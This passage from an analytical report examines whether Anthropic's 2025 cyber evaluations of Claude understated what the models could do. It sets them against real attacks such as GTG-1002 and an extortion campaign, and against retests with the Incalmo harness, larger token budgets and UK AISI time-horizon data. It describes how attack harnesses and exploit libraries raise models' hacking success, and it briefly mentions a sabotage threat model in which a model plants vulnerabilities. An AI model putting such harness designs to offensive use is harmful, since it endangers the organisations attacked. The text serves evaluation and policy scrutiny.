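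Anthropic's definition also doesn't say what "substantially" means. Anthropic did choose a number in its survey on automating AI research, where it treated a median productivity gain below threefold as part of a reassuring result. If the same threshold applied to hacking, the estimate for GTG-1002 would be well above it, and the extortionist could be on either side. The ransomware seller's gain can't be expressed as a ratio, because he apparently started from nothing. But there is no reason why threefold should be the right threshold for crime. Doubling the output of a few elite groups might do less damage than a 20% gain for every extortionist in the world, so a sensible threshold would depend on how many people get the uplift as well as on its size.

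### What Anthropic did with the definitions afterwards

Even a clear finding that an attack met one of the definitions would not have obliged Anthropic to act, because the labels were informal and its Responsible Scaling Policy attached no safeguards to them.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 eleven days after it disclosed the espionage campaign, and dropped the labels. It wrote in the system card that it had used them only for convenience. It kept the threat models in much the same words but removed the cost figures.

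Anthropic also explained for the first time in its system cards why its policy had no cyber threshold. The company was highly uncertain whether a single cyberattack could reach the scale the policy called catastrophic, and no past attack had. This explains much about the earlier verdicts. By Anthropic's estimate, cyberattacks already cost at least $100 billion a year without any single incident on that scale. A wave of small attacks could therefore add hundreds of billions of dollars to the annual total and still not count as catastrophic, although Anthropic had listed such a wave as one of its two main worries at ASL-3.

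In the same chapter, Anthropic mentioned both the extortion case and GTG-1002. It wrote that the threat might change as models became more autonomous and that it might have to reconsider its assessments and safeguards. It again concluded that the model "does not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". On the Cybench challenges in its test set, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 82% of single attempts on average, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5.

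The paragraph containing the verdict is almost identical to the one from May. It repeats the claim that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without help for the first time, although Opus 4 had already done so. Anthropic probably reused the text. Reusing it doesn't make the verdict wrong, but nothing in the paragraph suggests that the two campaigns affected the verdict.

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 has four thresholds, none for hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. The policy describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no dollar figure. None of the 2025 campaigns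 came close to causing harm on that scale.

The version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes three further revisions, in April and May, which clarified the threshold for AI research, changed the arrangements for outside review, and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of the descriptions mentions hacking. Anthropic issued another revision, version 3.4, on 8 July.

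The policy also requires regular risk reports. The first, from February 2026, covers the same four categories and rates the risk in each as low or very low. Its chapter on sabotage considers the possibility that a model might itself insert and exploit vulnerabilities in the systems of the organisation using it. None of the four categories covers hacking by people using a model, as in the 2025 attacks.

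An appendix to the risk report lists Anthropic's criteria for prioritising threats. Anthropic looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and in which AI has a clear role. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. It also considers how hard it is to get early warning of a threat and respond in time.

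The appendix does not apply these criteria to cyberattacks, and they support different conclusions. Cyberattacks are common and expensive, and the 2025 cases are a specific reason to think AI is changing the pattern of attacks. Anthropic also describes expected damage as the sum of each harm's probability times its size. On that measure, a likely 1% rise in cybercrime would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, about as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion to $1 trillion.

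The early-warning criterion is a reason for leaving hacking out. Attacks like those of 2025 become visible while the damage is still limited, so a developer has some chance to respond before it grows, which may not be true of a biological weapon. That is a reasonable argument for putting hacking lower on the list, but only if the developer notices the attacks. Anthropic found both the extortionist and the Vietnam attacker through ad hoc searches, and the Vietnam campaign had lasted nine months.

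## Whether the 2025 tests drew out all the models could do

A 2025 score was too low if the same model does much better when retested with better tools, more attempts or a larger budget. Newer Claude models solve hacking challenges that the 2025 models failed, but that doesn't show the 2025 scores were too low, because a better model should score higher on the same test. Even if a score was too low, Anthropic's judgment was wrong only if the higher score would have changed it, and Anthropic had named no cyber score that would.

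### How much later models improved

Cybench became too easy for Claude models within a few months. *Cybench*, an online summary of Claude's results on the benchmark, gives average single-attempt success rates on the 35 challenges that Anthropic runs. The rate was 60% for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, 89% for Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Anthropic's own system card reports a score of 82% for Opus 4.5, seven points lower. The model was the same, so the difference probably comes from the choice of challenges or the setup.

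It took longer for any model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly defended organisations whose networks an attacker has already entered.

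The institute also tracks time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 80% reliability and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later substantially exceeded that faster trend.

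AISI put Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes. Six months after its release, the horizon would have reached about 27 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or about 39 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, but the gap is too large for either to explain.

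The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the safety research company Lyptus Research, which involved ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. So the estimates of the pace up to early 2026 are roughly the same. They show that the institute's forecast in late 2025 was too slow, but not whether anyone had underrated Opus 4 in May.

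### Sonnet 4 with two different harnesses

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) directly retested Sonnet 4 with the harness of the same name, which Anthropic had used on its cyber ranges in February and May 2025. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, gave Sonnet 4 five attempts at each network with Incalmo and five with ExpertPromptShell, and stopped each attempt after 75 minutes. Lucas works at Anthropic and the others at Carnegie Mellon University.

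ExpertPromptShell is a much simpler harness, in which the model issues commands in a terminal. The researchers wrote its prompt with help from a security expert at a leading AI company. They chose it for the comparison because it had done best in a smaller trial of existing harnesses on ten of the networks.

| Result for Sonnet 4 on 40 networks | With ExpertPromptShell | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
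| Took at least one critical asset in at least one attempt | 3 | 37 |
| Took at least one critical asset in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Took at least half of the critical assets over the five attempts | 0 | 21 |
| Took all the critical assets over the five attempts | 0 | 9 |

With Incalmo, Claude only plans the attack, choosing among five tasks: scanning a network, breaking into another machine, searching a machine for information, gaining more control over it, and copying data out. Ordinary programs then carry out each task using a library of known exploits. Other software records what the attack has found so far and suggests which machines it could reach next. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

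Without that help, models using ExpertPromptShell completed between 1% and 30% of the tasks the researchers had identified as necessary for each attack. They pursued irrelevant tasks, ran incorrect commands and filled their working memory with output.

How much of the improvement came from Claude is debatable, because Incalmo's programs did the hacking and the choice of model made little difference. Ten models from three companies, including small and old ones, each succeeded on six to nine of ten networks. On a network modelled on the 2017 data theft from the credit agency Equifax, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 took every database with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 with the simpler harness got a single file.

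Singer and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrow ones, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw, none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. When Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all the tasks as well as plan them, it failed on all three networks they tried. When it carried out only one of the five tasks and programs did the rest, whether it succeeded depended on the task. Sonnet 4 gave similar results. The researchers allowed only ten interactions per task to limit the cost, so the models might have done better with more.

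The experiment's results may depend more on Incalmo, a very good hacking program, than on Claude's own skill. That matters much less for judging what an attacker can do with Claude, because attackers can write programs too, and Singer and colleagues published their code. Like Incalmo, GTG-1002's framework kept track of the attack outside the model and connected Claude to existing tools. But Claude did more of the detailed work in that campaign than it did with Incalmo, and people checked the results, so Incalmo's success rate can't be applied to the campaign.

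The experiment affects Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on the ranges with Incalmo in May, so that result included the benefit of a strong harness. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on the ranges then, so the 37 networks fill a gap in the evidence about that model.

The September tests are the most open to doubt, because Anthropic took the models' failures with a bare command line as evidence of a critical gap in autonomous ability. Sonnet 4's jump from 3 networks to 37 gives reason to doubt that tests with a bare command line show what a well-equipped attacker could do. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had run the same networks with and without the harness. Its September networks may have contained weaknesses that Incalmo's library doesn't cover, in which case the harness would have helped less.

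Singer and colleagues also made the attack fairly easy, since their networks contained known weaknesses and nobody defended them. Incalmo failed on three networks where the model had to scan again from inside, apparently because the model didn't account for the network looking different from there. In the university experiment by Lin and colleagues, which used a real network, a better harness nearly tripled GPT-5's score, a smaller gain than Incalmo's but in a more realistic setting.

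### Short attempts and long ones

A model may need more time within a single attempt as well as more attempts, because each attempt starts from scratch. Testers usually limit that time by capping the number of tokens. If a challenge takes 10 million tokens to solve, thirty attempts capped at 2.5 million tokens each would use 75 million tokens and all fail, while one attempt capped at 50 million could succeed.

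*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared spending a budget on several short attempts with spending it on one long attempt. Short attempts were the weakest substitute for a long one on tasks where the model works step by step in an environment that keeps the effects of its earlier actions. Those tasks came from programming and mathematics, but a hacking challenge works the same way, so pass@30 may be a less generous test than it appears.

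In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported the results of raising the limits on private hacking tests run by Britain's AISI and by Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens, and its harness summarised earlier work so that the model didn't run out of memory. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a criminal could easily afford.

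AISI wrote that until November 2025 extra budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work, recovered badly from mistakes and stopped making progress. The extortionist and GTG-1002 could only have used models released before then, so a larger budget would probably have raised those models' scores less than it raises scores now.

Some evidence, however, suggests that tests may have missed part of what the older models could do. McFadyen and colleagues looked at the institute's results for ten models on 71 CTF challenges and found that all ten, including Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. But they counted a model as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so a model could meet that standard and gain almost nothing in practice.

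Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on the 32-step attack, even though the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues thought it had reached the limit of its ability there. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on its ranges, reports no plateau in the trend across seven models released up to February 2026. Both can be true if the newer models account for most of the continued growth. The levelling-off supports Anthropic's September view that Sonnet 4.5 could not run a long attack alone, at least with the simple harness the institute used.

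Neither of these cyber retests included Opus 4. AISI's results for it on CTF challenges come from attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens, a limit the institute calls relatively low. McFadyen and colleagues did retest Opus 4 on tasks other than hacking. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, it was still improving at 10 million tokens, though the six models tested gained only about 1.3 points on average beyond the usual limit of about 7.3 million. On very hard mathematics, it levelled off earlier than newer models did.

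#### How much a small budget may have hidden in 2025

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the effect of a larger token budget on newer models. At the level of the best 2026 models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one unnamed recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

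The institute also found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which allows a rough estimate for spring 2025.

1. If horizons at 2.5 million tokens double every 4.7 months, they double about 2.6 times in a year.
2. At 50 million tokens they would double 60% more often, or about 4.1 times.
3. The gap between the two budgets therefore widened by about 1.5 doublings over the year, a factor of about 2.9.
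4. The gap is now a factor of 7, so a year earlier it would have been about 2.4.

By this estimate, the best models of spring 2025 could do tasks about two and a half times as long with the larger budget, compared with seven times for the best models of 2026. The true factor is probably smaller, because progress at 2.5 million tokens has recently been faster than one doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate also depends on Opus 4 being typical of the best models at the time. It suggests that a small budget understated what the models could do in 2025, but not by enough to explain the difference between a 16-minute task and a day's work.

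Anthropic's own limits may have been more or less generous than the institute's. The estimate therefore applies directly only to the institute's scores.

### What Anthropic found by repeating its tests

Anthropic's October 2025 post *Building AI for cyber defenders* gives several results for the same model under different conditions. The largest difference is on CyberGym, where the model must reproduce known flaws in real software. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% with thirty tries and no such limit. Anthropic pointed out that real attackers can spend far more than $2.

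Extra tries had a smaller effect on Cybench. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges within ten tries and a little over 80% within thirty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9% within ten tries, and 15 of 34, or 44%, within thirty when Anthropic tested it for its system card. The sets of challenges differ slightly, so the comparison is rough. On Cybench, at least, changing the model made more difference than tripling the number of tries. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher in one try than Opus 4.1 did in ten.

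Anthropic wrote that running the tests many times revealed impressive performance even from models "several generations older". It had been giving its models thirty attempts at most challenges since February, so it was mostly defending its existing practice rather than admitting that earlier tests had missed something. The remark does raise the question of whether the private challenges in the Sonnet 4.5 card understated what the model could do, because Anthropic scored them by the average success rate in a single attempt.

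In the post, Anthropic also cited two cases of misuse, alongside its test results and a government-run contest in automated vulnerability hunting, as signs that AI had started to matter in cybersecurity. One was the extortion case, which Anthropic said would previously have required a whole team. The other was espionage against critical telecommunications infrastructure by an actor who resembled Chinese state groups. Anthropic did not discuss whether these cases were consistent with its earlier verdicts, although four days earlier it had published the Sonnet 4.5 card, which included the red teamers' doubts about autonomous operations.

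Anthropic said that real defensive work was more complicated than its tests could capture, and that real problems were consistently harder. This implies that good scores overstate how useful a model is, whereas the attacks suggest that the tests understated what the models could do. The two observations may differ because a defender has to fix a particular system, while an attacker can skip a difficult one.

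### Whether anyone has said the 2025 tests fell short

The British institute has come closest, but it criticizes test methods in general. In March 2026 it wrote that standard evaluation setups "may now be underestimating" models' hacking abilities. It has also said that its own limit of 2.5 million tokens, combined with a simple harness, artificially lowers success rates. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon.

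Neither statement is about Claude Opus 4 or Anthropic's verdict on it. The word "now" also matters, because AISI thinks the problem became serious with models released from November 2025. It now recommends reporting a model's results over a range of budgets instead of at a single one, which lets readers see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

Irregular argues more broadly, in its paper on scenario tests, that testing tasks one at a time hides a model's failures to combine them, and that such tests therefore "underestimate operational risk". That conclusion follows only if a person or a harness combines the tasks for the model, as with UK AISI's similar point about puzzles.

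The chapter on cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report does not discuss the 2025 tests. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, when newer models were on sale, so its cases wouldn't show what Opus 4 could have done.

Two of its general findings bear on how Anthropic reasoned in 2025. Anthropic now considers AI more dangerous across the whole course of an attack than in writing exploits, which many commentators focus on. In February 2025 it had treated exploiting insecure software as the skill a model needed before it could help much. The second finding is that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious cases. The Sonnet 4.5 verdict had relied heavily on the model's inability to run a whole attack alone. If a supervised model can do as much damage as an autonomous one,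 that inability is much less reassuring.

The chapter also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of better models and better harnesses outside a laboratory. A French-speaking hacktivist working alone with stolen access keys targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14. He used a publicly available attack framework as well as Claude. Anthropic says campaigns of this kind would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This could be true because Claude had improved, because free frameworks had appeared, or both.

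Some evidence supports the harness as an explanation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes both of the best-known 2025 campaigns. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the work of AI agents, rather than for their technical skill.
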